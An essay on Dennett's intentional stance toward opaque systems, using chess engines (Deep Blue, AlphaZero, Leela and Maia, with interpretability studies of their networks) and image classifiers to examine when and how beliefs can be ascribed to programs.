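# The intentional stance toward opaque systems: chess engines, image classifiers and theorem provers

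## The three stances and the claim about opacity

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor assumes it has certain beliefs and goals, works out what it would be sensible to do given those, and expects it to do that. People take this stance toward one another all day without noticing. They also take it toward animals and machines, as when they say that a dog thinks it is going for a walk or that a chess program wants to trade queens. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished this stance from two other ways of predicting a system and asked when each is worth using.

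One common explanation of the habit is that people fall into it when they cannot see how a machine works. A short version appears in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and his essay depends on ascribing beliefs to arbitrary computer programs. Ascribing a belief here means saying that a system believes something without yet settling whether it literally does.

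A reader asked for a simple, transparent program to which anyone could meaningfully ascribe a belief. One reply was that quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists, could be said to believe that 5 is less than 6. Another cited the essay's own examples: a chess program, an image classifier, a program that deduces conclusions from stored facts, one that simulates physics, and one that makes forecasts by solving an optimisation problem over a matrix. The reader objected that these were all "pretty opaque", meaning that their inner workings were not immediately obvious, so it was natural to take the intentional stance toward them. The reader asked about a program that adds two numbers instead. Somebody then proposed a theorem prover that searches through proofs at random, which is about as easy to describe as a program can be.

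### Predicting an alarm clock

Someone who adopts the physical stance toward an alarm clock set for seven predicts what it will do from the laws of nature and physical facts such as the charge in the battery, the friction in the gears and the temperature of the room. This is far too much work for a clock in working order. But only the physical stance helps when conditions are strange enough, and Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a clock full of liquid helium.

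In practice, everybody uses the design stance to predict what an alarm clock will do. The owner assumes the clock will work as designed, sees the alarm hand at seven, and expects the clock to ring then. As Dennett points out, the owner need not know or care whether the clock has a spring or a battery, brass wheels or silicon chips. A repairer can take the same stance in more detail, considering which gear drives which but not what metal the gears are made of, and will get more detailed predictions. At any level of detail, the predictions fail if the clock is broken.

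From the intentional stance, one would reason that the clock wants to wake its owner at seven and believes it is now ten to seven, so it will wait ten minutes and then ring. This prediction is correct, but it adds nothing to the one already made from the design stance, because whoever made it read the "belief" off the dial and the "goal" off the alarm hand. An ascription that fits the behaviour but predicts nothing beyond a plain description of it is a trivial ascription.

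The intentional stance is more useful for predicting a mouse. Dennett observes that if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about maze experiments or mouse brains. In the later paper, he describes how we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then work out what desires it ought to have. We predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a rule of thumb, we credit the system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trusted friend who was mistaken. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise that assumption when the system falls short of it.

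Each step from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance saves effort and adds an assumption. An owner who relies on the design stance assumes that nothing has broken. A chess player who expects the machine to play the best move also assumes that it is well designed, so a weakness in the program will make the prediction wrong even when every part is working.

### When the stance pays off

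Dennett expects the intentional stance to give good results only when two conditions hold. We must have reason to suppose that the system's design is optimal, or near enough, for some goal, and we must doubt that anyone could practically predict the system from the design stance or the physical stance. He thought the chess computers of his day met both conditions. The alarm clock fails the second, because the design stance already predicts its behavior easily.

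Opacity bears only on practicality. If a system's workings are hidden or too complicated to follow, the physical and design stances are hard to use, which is all that Dennett's practicality condition requires. Opacity is not evidence that the system is well designed. For example, nobody standing below a slope of loose snow can calculate when it will slide, but attributing goals to the slope does not improve the prediction, because there is no goal that would make sliding at a particular time the sensible choice.

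A thought experiment of Dennett's supports the same point, though he uses it for a different purpose. Explorers on a distant planet find things that move about, multiply and decay, but otherwise do not resemble human beings. The explorers know nothing about what is inside them. They can still start making intentional predictions if they have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, because then the creatures will mostly respond to common events in ways that help their kind to propagate. The explorers identify what is dangerous and what is beneficial to creatures of this constitution, estimate which goals and which information would serve them, and ascribe beliefs and desires to match. These predictions depend on the assumption about selection. Without it, the explorers would be just as ignorant of the creatures' insides but would have no basis for the predictions.

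"Design" has to be understood loosely here. In *True Believers*, Dennett reports an electrician's explanation of how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the pump can be protected by building a better, more obvious one. Neither a person nor natural selection designed lightning. Dennett grants that the strategy may work for the wrong reasons in such cases, but it does work a little. The strategy seems to depend on having some reason, whatever its source, to expect behaviour that comes close to the best for some goal.

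### Kinds of opacity

The phrase "not immediately obvious" runs together situations that call for different remedies.

An observer faces an *unknown mechanism* when nobody has told or shown them how the system works. Examples are a child with an alarm clock and the explorer on the planet. The observer can learn this from an explanation or by taking the system apart.

An observer faces an *incalculable output* when they know how a system works but cannot work out in time what it will do. Further explanation would not help them, but more time or a second computer might. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance, though the designers had plenty of information about the program.

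An *uninterpreted mechanism* is one whose parts can all be inspected, though nobody can say what they represent or why they work. Christiano's matrix forecaster is meant to resemble this, and so is a classifier that a computer found by searching many candidate programs for one that did well on past examples. An observer might trace every step of the calculation, and even finish it in time, without knowing what the steps represent.

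Each of these kinds of opacity is relative to an observer, so calling a system opaque is incomplete without saying to whom. The child doesn't know how the clock works, but the clockmaker does. An opponent with two minutes left may be unable to calculate a chess program's next move, while an analyst with all night may manage it. Even when nobody can say what the program's parts represent, that is a fact about current human knowledge, and new research could change it without any change to the program.

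This also makes the reader's verdict on Christiano's examples seem hasty. His deduction program takes a question and some context, makes a short series of deductions from the context and a set of axioms (such as the rules of poker, or that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying), and gives an answer consistent with them. The program may seem mysterious to someone who sees only its answers, but a person with a log of the deductions can follow every one, unless the axioms use concepts foreign to human thought, which Christiano allows might happen. Yet ascribing beliefs is easiest in this example, because if the program deduces that Bob is lying, we can say it believes Bob is lying.

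### Getting from a program to its beliefs

Dennett's recipe uses the beliefs we ascribe to a system to predict its behaviour. Christiano wanted to define what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than some simpler program, so he had to start with the simpler program and work out what it believes. He sketches three ascription procedures, which are rules that take a system and return beliefs to ascribe to it.

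The simplest way to identify a program's beliefs is to ask it questions in some suitable encoding. We can treat its answers as its beliefs, or look for a set of beliefs about unobserved facts that would explain the answers. As he says of a similar procedure, this goes wrong with a speaker of another language or with anyone who is not answering honestly.

A different procedure runs the intentional stance backwards, inferring the program's beliefs from its behaviour and an assumed goal. An observer shows the program a chess position, sees which move it makes, assumes that it is trying to win, and works out what beliefs would make the move sensible. The program might believe that a particular line of play ends in a win for Black, or it might believe a general rule, such as that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's worth of time).

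Solving for beliefs gives too many solutions. Christiano notes that one could equally suppose the chess program is trying to look like a human player, in which case its moves reveal beliefs about what humans do. Dennett makes the same point with a man standing under a tree, whose behaviour shows that he believes it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. Another commenter under Christiano's essay objected that for any agent that is less than perfectly rational, the interpreter has to specify the irrationality himself, and so prescribes the beliefs he meant to discover.

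Dennett deals with this by looking for fixed points: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption of good design. Christiano instead accepts every reasonable ascription, and does not claim there is a unique answer even to what a human being "really" believes. This causes him little difficulty, because his better-informed system has to outdo all the ascribed beliefs anyway, and he expects the crazier ones to be easier to outdo.

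Christiano's remaining procedure can work without attributing goals to the program. It is based on which facts the program's output depends on. Suppose a program returns 1 when given the number 113327, and would have returned 0 if that number had been composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). Then we can say the program knows that 113327 is prime. If it only *probably* would have returned 0, we can say it knows the number is probably prime. But 113327 is prime and could not have been otherwise, so the test depends on what the program would have done in an impossible situation. Christiano says he is unsure whether the idea can be made precise.

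An observer can also apply these procedures to part of a system, or to a system under particular conditions. The observer might attribute two sets of beliefs to a program that gives different answers in Spanish and English, or credit a component that arranges data in memory with beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

With this much freedom, an observer could find beliefs anywhere, so Christiano requires that the ascription not itself do the "hard work". Suppose a program prints back whatever number it receives. An observer could test the printed number for primality on a separate machine and announce that the program believes it to be prime. The announcement might be accurate about the number, but the program contributed nothing to its accuracy. A real primality tester does the testing itself, and the observer only has to read the result.

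Many cases fall between those two. Suppose a program simulates a room atom by atom, and the room contains two people, Alice and Bob. In some sense the program contains everything about what Alice will do next, but an observer can extract it only by working out which atoms make up Alice, which may take a lot of work. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, but he admits that the vagueness of "reasonable" starts to cause problems here. He has no definition of the word and works from examples instead.

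None of these procedures refers to what the observer knows about the mechanism. An observer with the complete source code can still put questions to a program, rationalise its choices, or trace what its output depends on, and the code would help with the tracing.

### What "natural" could mean

The reader's remark, that it is natural to take the intentional stance toward opaque systems, could express any of three claims.

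The claim about opacity could be causal, meaning that opacity leads people to ascribe beliefs to machines. This psychological claim could be true even if every such ascription were mistaken. One could test it by checking whether people talk less about what a machine thinks once someone has explained how it works, and whether they avoid such talk about transparent machines. The claim would be wrong if some other feature of the machines, or of the people watching them, caused the ascriptions, even if opacity and such talk often occurred together.

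The claim could be that opacity makes ascribing beliefs useful for prediction. Dennett's two conditions give this some support, but not enough, because opacity removes the competing methods without ensuring that the intentional one works. An opaque system whose behaviour nobody can predict by ascribing beliefs would count against the claim, as would a transparent system for which the ascriptions remained useful. The kind of opacity also matters. In *True Believers* Dennett allows that even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to keep a clear conception of a remote-controlled space probe without thinking of it as wanting, trying and avoiding. These engineers know the mechanism but cannot hold all of it in mind.

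The claim could also be about correctness, meaning that opacity is part of what makes it right to say that the system believes something. This is by far the boldest reading, since it would mean that a machine has beliefs only relative to people who cannot see how it works. Dennett gave this reading some support in his first paper, where he wrote that whether a thing counts as an intentional system depends on who is trying to predict it and by what strategy. But he claimed there only that ascribing beliefs to intentional systems helps with prediction, not that they really have beliefs, so the relativity caused no problem.

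By 1981 Dennett was making a stronger claim, that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This made relativity to the observer a problem, since he suggested it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He conceded that he had sometimes invited that reading, and he set out to discourage it. He argued that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed if they did is an objective matter. If he is right, opacity cannot be part of what makes an ascription correct, because opacity varies from one observer to the next and the success of the stance does not.

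His account still depends partly on the observer. He dismisses trivial ascriptions in part because they give us no predictive power that we did not already have, and what people already have varies. Someone who has never learned to read a dial gains something from hearing that the clock intends to ring in ten minutes, even though its owner does not.

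## A chess engine seen by its opponent

Anyone playing against a chess program wants to predict its next move. In 1971 Dennett used this problem to compare the three stances, starting with the two that are of little use to the player.

To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, the player would have to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until type hit the paper and printed the reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle. Quantum randomness would not prevent it, because its tiny effects cancel out in a digital machine unless somebody has added a radium "randomizer". But the machine has far too many parts for anyone to finish tracing the energy through them.

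The design stance takes less work. The player gets a copy of the program and follows its instructions, assuming that each part does its job. The parts can be large, such as one that proposes strategies and another that tests their consequences, or as small as transistors. Thinking in large parts saves effort, but predicting a move still takes too long. A typical middlegame position has about thirty legal moves, so a program that examines every sequence of four moves, two by each side, has to look at about 810,000 sequences. A person who could judge one per second without stopping would need more than nine days to predict a single reply. This player therefore can't work out the program's moves in practice, even if he understands every line of the code.

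The player asks what the best move would be and expects the machine to make it. To answer, he has to assume that the machine has certain goals, such as giving checkmate, winning pieces and defending itself, and that some matter more than others. He also has to assume that it has certain information, some of which may be wrong. The best move may depend on whether the machine has information that he can't see four moves ahead, or that he is too fond of exchanging knights and bishops.

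The player in effect substitutes his own calculation for the program's. This works when both are good enough at chess to arrive at the same move. If only one move saves the program's queen, a beginner can predict it without knowing how the program works, and would predict the same move from any other decent program. In a quiet position with ten moves of about equal merit, assuming that the program will play well barely helps him predict which one it will choose. Dennett admits that these predictions are "very precarious". They can also fail because the player has misjudged the program's goals or information, because the program has a weakness, or because it finds better moves than he does.

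Dennett was writing about machines that a good club player could beat. Engines now play far better than any human, so a player who expects the engine to play the best move he can find will often be wrong because the engine has found a better one.

### Doubts about real belief

Dennett sees little difference between saying that the machine "has information" about the position and saying that it has beliefs, though a player might feel safer saying the first. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information only in a weak sense. The machine has to possess its information in a stronger sense, because it uses the information to choose a move, and possessing information in that sense is much like believing it.

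Dennett calls lingering doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs "misplaced", because he claims only that ascribing them helps with prediction. Whether the player calls them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots", he will do the same calculation and predict the same move. If he refuses to take the intentional stance toward the computer, he can "accept its checkmates". He can also change stances without contradicting himself, treating the machine as an opponent during a game, as a program when he redesigns it and as a physical object when he repairs it.

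This is a good argument that the player can ignore the question, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer. Dennett was not trying to show that in 1971. He described the machine's rationality as "pinched and artificial" and said that we need not take the same attitude toward it as toward something we consider conscious.

The question becomes harder to ignore when two systems behave alike for different reasons. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, a reprint of an essay written some thirty years earlier), the philosopher Stephen Stich discusses Dennett's example of two robots that imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method. Dennett holds that we can predict either robot's actions equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs to it.

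When few pieces are left, a chess program can consult a tablebase, a file that lists the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. A program that looks up its moves and one that works them out might play a rook ending identically, and their opponent could usefully say that both know how to win. Stich, who thinks beliefs are states that help cause behaviour, would want to know how each program worked internally before agreeing.

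### Expecting to lose without knowing how

A player who can't predict a stronger opponent's moves can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about AI and its dangers, imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart. To guess either man's next move, he would choose the best move he could see, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. He therefore asks what he expects to happen when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

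He answers that the belief is about how the game will end. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and the less on draws and wins for Mr. G. Kasparov wins in a vast number of possible final positions but draws or loses in a vast number of others, so the belief can turn out to be wrong.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system converts the difference *d* between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

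expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 100 points above his opponent should average about 0.64 points per game, and one rated 400 points above should average about 0.91. The rating formula uses no information about the moves or the players' beliefs and goals, so one might doubt that the intentional stance contributes anything to these predictions. If Kasparov usually wins, perhaps we expect him to win again only because of his record.

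Yudkowsky thinks that goals are essential. He can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes Kasparov can achieve it. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had started from a different house. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

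The intentional stance lets us predict what a system will do in new conditions, even when its past results don't, provided that we are right about what it wants and knows. Suppose that Kasparov agrees to play a game in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. We can't predict his play from his record at ordinary chess, but if we assume that he understands the new rules and wants to win, we expect him to start giving pieces away. We should not expect this of an ordinary chess engine, because nobody has given it the new goal.

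Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had made too much of this. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path between the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another replied that someone who knew the probabilities for each bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but knowing the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he would win.

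That reply is not quite right. If we had the correct probabilities for Kasparov's moves in every possible position, and the same for his opponent, we could calculate his chance of winning without considering his goals. But an amateur can only guess at these probabilities. He might put 30% on one move and 20% on another because he can't tell which is better. A machine that chose its moves at random using his guesses would play badly and lose to a grandmaster. Yet the amateur is right to expect Kasparov to beat Mr. G, because he expects Kasparov's moves, whatever they are, to be good and to work together.

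A reader of a 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, made a similar objection about coins. We can't predict individual tosses, but we can be confident that about half of a large number will be heads, and nobody thinks the coin is intelligent. The difference is that almost every long sequence of tosses gives this result. About 95% of all sequences of 1,000 tosses contain between 469 and 531 heads. Almost no sequence of randomly chosen legal moves would beat a grandmaster, so a player who reliably does is achieving something that chance would not.

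All of this applies even when the mechanism is known. One of the commenters observed that we can know exactly how a thermostat works and predict the temperature of a room without being able to predict when the heating will come on. A chess programmer playing against his own engine is in much the same position. He can also use his expectation that the engine will play well. If it leaves a rook where he can take it, he should suspect that taking the rook would be a mistake.

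### What declining a pawn reveals

That suspicion involves reasoning from a move to what the engine believes. In *True Believers*, Dennett reasons in the opposite direction, saying that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want to. But a player usually sees only the move. Suppose the engine declines to take an undefended pawn. Does it believe the pawn is a trap?

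Let us say that an engine trying to win would decline with probability 0.9 if it believed this, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Before seeing the move, the player considers it equally likely that the engine has the belief and that it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it has the belief, given that it declined, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose that the engine aims to play like a timid human who would leave the pawn alone whether or not it was a trap. It declines with probability 0.9 in either case, so the calculation becomes

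(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The engine made the same move in the same position, but the player can no longer treat the move as evidence of what the engine believes about the pawn.

Some engines do have an aim like this. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson described Maia, an engine they trained to predict the moves that human players of a given strength would make, including their mistakes.

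A player who doesn't know what kind of engine he faces has to work out its aim and its belief together. The table assumes that all four combinations are equally likely at first. In the last column, the engine has taken another pawn, one that everyone can see is safe. An engine trying to win takes such a pawn with probability 0.9, and the timid one does so with probability 0.1.

| Aim | Believes the first pawn is a trap? | Chance of declining it | Probability after it declines | Probability after it also takes the safe pawn |
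|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Win | Yes | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Win | No | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Play timidly | Yes | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Play timidly | No | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

After the first move, the probability that the engine believes in the trap is 0.64. The second move, taking the safe pawn, has nothing to do with the trap, but it raises that probability to 0.83 because it is evidence that the engine is trying to win.

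More observations can therefore help the player only to choose between explanations he has considered. He might not have thought of an engine that imitates someone who is timid on one side of the board and greedy on the other. Over thousands of games, most explanations of this kind will either fail or become absurdly complicated, which might seem to solve the problem.

The commenter who objected to Christiano's essay, on the ground that the interpreter has to specify the system's irrationality himself, compared inferring beliefs from outputs to inferring preferences from outputs. He said he had shown the latter to be impossible in general, even if we favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make the argument about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Applied to chess, the argument is that an engine that wants to win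 and always chooses the best move for its goal behaves exactly like one that wants to lose and always chooses the worst. The second description is hardly more complicated than the first, and no number of games could distinguish between them, because both predict the same moves.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats systems as random processes with inputs and outputs. It shows that every system can be interpreted as having something like beliefs and goals, though the interpretation may be trivial.

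Christiano counts every reasonable ascription, so he would accept both that the engine fears a trap and that it imitates a timid human. In reply to another comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, he even allows a procedure to ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs to a program. He says a better-informed system would find it hard to match only those beliefs that are accurate because the program did real work.

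This may be enough for Christiano's purposes, but the player still has to decide what to do. If the engine saw a trap, he should find out what it was, since he may have set it by accident. If the engine is timid, he can leave other pawns undefended without much risk. He can ignore the theory that the engine is trying to lose but is very bad at it, because that theory would never change what he should do.

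### Engines that blunder

Dennett would reject the engine that wants to lose because it is so irrational. Stich argues that Dennett demands far too much rationality of a system with beliefs. An ideally rational system has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from what it believes, and people don't meet that standard. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Stich says that this ordinary explanation makes no sense if having beliefs requires ideal rationality.

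Stich's examples are about people, but the objection is even stronger for chess engines. The rules and the position of the pieces determine whether White can force a win. An ideally rational engine that knew both would know the answer, and would never be wrong about whether a pawn was a trap. Outside the endings covered by tablebases, no engine meets this standard. We can say that an engine knows where the pieces are without meaning that it knows everything that follows.

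Stich makes the same point with Oscar, an engineer who fails to stop a dangerous operation at a factory. Oscar's data entailed an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a warning, but the theorem needed to derive it was not discovered until six months after the accident. Nobody would say that Oscar believed the equation before the accident.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work and calls them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, talk of a system's beliefs and desires makes sense only to the extent that the system is rational. If an engine plays a strange move, we first ask whether we have misjudged its information or goals. If it keeps playing badly, we gradually give up the assumption that it is rational and end up predicting its moves from the design stance.

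Early engines that searched to a fixed depth were prone to the horizon effect. If an engine was going to lose its queen within the moves it could examine, it might give away a pawn or two to delay the loss until just beyond that limit, and then evaluate the position as though the queen were safe. A player who knew the search depth could predict this blunder from the design stance. He could also say that the engine thought it had saved its queen, which would help him predict that it would keep giving away pawns.

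Dennett once claimed that intentional explanation could not, in principle, predict lapses. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett admits that chess players do predict them, with remarks such as "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". He considers these remarks loose generalisations about human weaknesses, and thinks that rigorous versions would be predictions from the design or physical stance.

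The soft line keeps the language of belief, but we start with a perfectly rational system and then specify which inferences the actual system fails to make. In 1971 Dennett doubted this approach too, saying that building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about one another's habits, but insisted that the assumption of rationality provides the underlying framework.

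Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, which is why we easily ascribe beliefs to someone who makes a familiar mistake but struggle when we can't imagine making the mistake ourselves. This seems right about the boy at the lemonade stand, but it works less well for a strong chess engine, whose opponent expects it to find moves he would miss. The soft line fits this case better because the player assumes the engine will play well and makes exceptions for the weaknesses he knows about.

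Dennett heard a good example of such an exception from the designer of a chess program, who complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out early is usually bad play, because the opponent can develop weaker pieces while attacking the queen with them. The designer said one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

The rival program contained many explicit representations, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the way its parts worked together. For example, a program might score a position higher for every square its pieces can reach, and a queen can reach far more squares once it has left its starting position. The programmer could write this rule without thinking about when the queen should move.

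The designer's remark is useful even though it attributes a bad idea to the program. It goes beyond the observation that the queen often moves early, because if the program behaves as though it believes it should bring its queen out early, it should find another route when the usual one is blocked. The designer wrote chess programs himself and understood them. He used the language of belief because it summarised an effect of the program that would have been hard to describe line by line.

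### Deep Blue's random move

An opponent who assumes that a machine plays well can also see a plan where there is none. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. Kasparov won the first game. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook to a square where it did no good, and resigned after Kasparov's reply.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports an explanation from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators. A bug had left the program unable to select a move, so a fail-safe chose one at random. The team fixed the bug the next day.

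Kasparov and his team knew nothing about this. Frederic Friedel, who advised him on computer chess, recalled that they analysed the game that evening and found that a more natural rook move also lost, after a long sequence ending in checkmate. According to Friedel, Kasparov decided that the machine had probably seen mates twenty or more moves away and had chosen a different losing move.

Silver suggests that this mistaken belief in the machine's foresight affected the rest of the match. Kasparov lost the second game, resigning in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. But he has denied that anxiety about the strange move explains his play, and there is better evidence that he misread the move than that this cost him the match.

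His reasoning resembles the inference about the free pawn. If a very strong engine plays a move that looks pointless, it is usually reasonable to suppose that the engine has seen something. Kasparov's team considered what the machine might know or be trying to avoid, but apparently not that it might have stopped choosing moves for reasons. They adjusted the information they ascribed to it before questioning its rationality, as Dennett says we normally do. Only someone who took the design or physical stance could have discovered the bug.

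In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review ten years after the match, Dennett objected to people who insist that Kasparov must play chess in an entirely different way from a computer. He argued that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, and that saying he uses insight or intuition only means that Kasparov doesn't know either. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that the methods are different, but it is not evidence that they are the same. Deep Blue's creators could at least examine its program, which is how they found that one of its moves had no chess reason behind it.

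### Looking inside neural chess networks

Examining the program is less helpful with engines that learn to play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It uses a search program written by people, guided by a neural network whose millions of numerical settings came from training. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers, but they aren't labelled to show which ones concern the king's safety. The network is an uninterpreted mechanism, at least until researchers find out what its parts represent.

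McGrath, Kapishnikov, Tomašev and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They began with concepts that a computer could calculate exactly, many of them from Stockfish, a conventional engine. These included the balance of material, king safety and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. For a large set of positions, they recorded the activity in each layer of the network and trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from that activity. They then tested the probes on new positions.

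The probes could recover many of the concepts, usually more accurately after the network had trained for longer. The researchers also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. During training, these values approached those in beginners' books, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. An opponent who said that AlphaZero thought a rook was worth more than a bishop would have correctly described part of how it evaluated positions.

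A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the king's safety, but the network might not use it, just as Dennett's sheikh doesn't use his encyclopaedia. To find out whether the information affects the choice of move, researchers have to alter it and see whether the move changes.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur, Georgiev and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The complete engine looks ahead because its search program examines future positions. The researchers removed the search and tested whether the network, which suggests a move after a single pass through its layers, had learned to look ahead by itself.

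They used about 22,000 chess puzzles that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network could not. They altered each puzzle slightly so that the original solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, then reran the original, replacing the network's activity for one square with its activity from the altered version. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the information stored at that square must have mattered.

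The destination square of the move that the player would make after the opponent's reply mattered surprisingly often. The researchers also found components that carried information from the squares involved in later moves to those involved in earlier ones. They trained a probe to predict the player's move after the opponent's reply from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time in positions where the network identified a single best line of play.

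It can be accurate to say that Leela makes a sacrifice because it expects to give checkmate on its next turn. The network represents the later move, and interfering with that representation changes the move it chooses now. But the researchers selected puzzles that required looking ahead, so we can't infer from their results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it sometimes considered more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

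Other research makes it harder to say what the network believes at any one time. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out, for each layer, which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped there. Later layers generally played better, but the network sometimes found the solution to a puzzle in a middle layer and then abandoned it for a worse move. One could say it knew the answer and changed its mind, or that only part of it ever knew. Its opponent, who sees only the final move, would conclude that it had missed the solution.

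These studies support attributing some beliefs about pieces, threats and future moves to the network, but they don't settle what it wants. Leela's developers trained it to predict the moves its search would choose and to estimate who would win. We could say that it suggests a strong move because it wants to win, or because it wants to match the search. Both descriptions fit as long as the search is good at winning.

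The same methods could help explain why the engine declined a free pawn. Researchers could look for a representation of the opponent's strongest reply to the capture and replace it with activity from a similar position where the capture is safe. If the engine then took the pawn, that would be good evidence that it had declined because it saw a trap. If it still declined, timidity would become a more likely explanation, although the network might also have stored the same information somewhere the researchers missed.

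## An image classifier that says "dog"

To make an image classifier, developers start with a large set of pictures that people have labelled "dog", "cat", "bicycle" and so on. They choose a type of program, usually a neural network, that uses millions of multiplications and additions to turn the brightness of each pixel into a score for each label. At first the numbers it multiplies by are random, and so are its answers. A training program runs it on a batch of pictures, adjusts each number so that the correct labels would have scored slightly higher, and goes on to the next batch. After many rounds, the developers stop changing the numbers and run the network on pictures that nobody has labelled.

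In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes this more abstractly, as searching over simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, then running that program on a new image. The developers wrote the search and chose the pictures, but nobody wrote the rule that separates dogs from cats.

John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grades systems by how much of them a person can follow. A short formula is "fathomable" because a person can hold all of it in mind. A long list of rules may be too long for that, but it is still "intelligible" because a person can go through it step by step. He thinks neural networks are neither. Anyone can inspect each step, but the steps interact in so many ways that going through them doesn't explain how the network reached its answer. Like AlphaZero's network, a classifier is therefore an uninterpreted mechanism even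 for its makers. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may not know which parts of a trained system came from their own decisions and which came from the data.

### What the classifier might believe

If the classifier outputs "dog" for a new photograph, the obvious interpretation is that it believes there is a dog in the scene. One could also say it believes that the picture resembles the ones people labelled "dog". In Christiano's example, a simple classifier may "believe" that the image contains a particular curve that typically appears in pictures labelled "dog".

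Beliefs can be false, so one way to separate these candidates is to ask when each of them would be.

| The picture | There is a dog in the scene | It resembles pictures labelled "dog" | It contains the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a lawn | True | True | True |
| A life-size china dog | False | True | True |
| A dog asleep under a blanket | True | False | False |
| A scarf that happens to fall in the same curve | False | False | True |

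A classifier would probably output "dog" for a china dog. This is a mistake if it believes there is a dog in the scene, but correct if it believes the image shows something that resembles a dog. The training favours the second interpretation, since it rewarded only agreement with the labels. If the labellers had called every china dog a dog, the classifier would have learned to do the same.

Any two pictures resemble each other in some respect. If the classifier believes only that the picture resembles the others in whatever respects the network responds to, the belief can never be false. Ascribing it is then trivial, because it adds nothing to reporting that the classifier output "dog". If the belief is about what looks alike to people, it can be false, and we can look for pictures that make it false.

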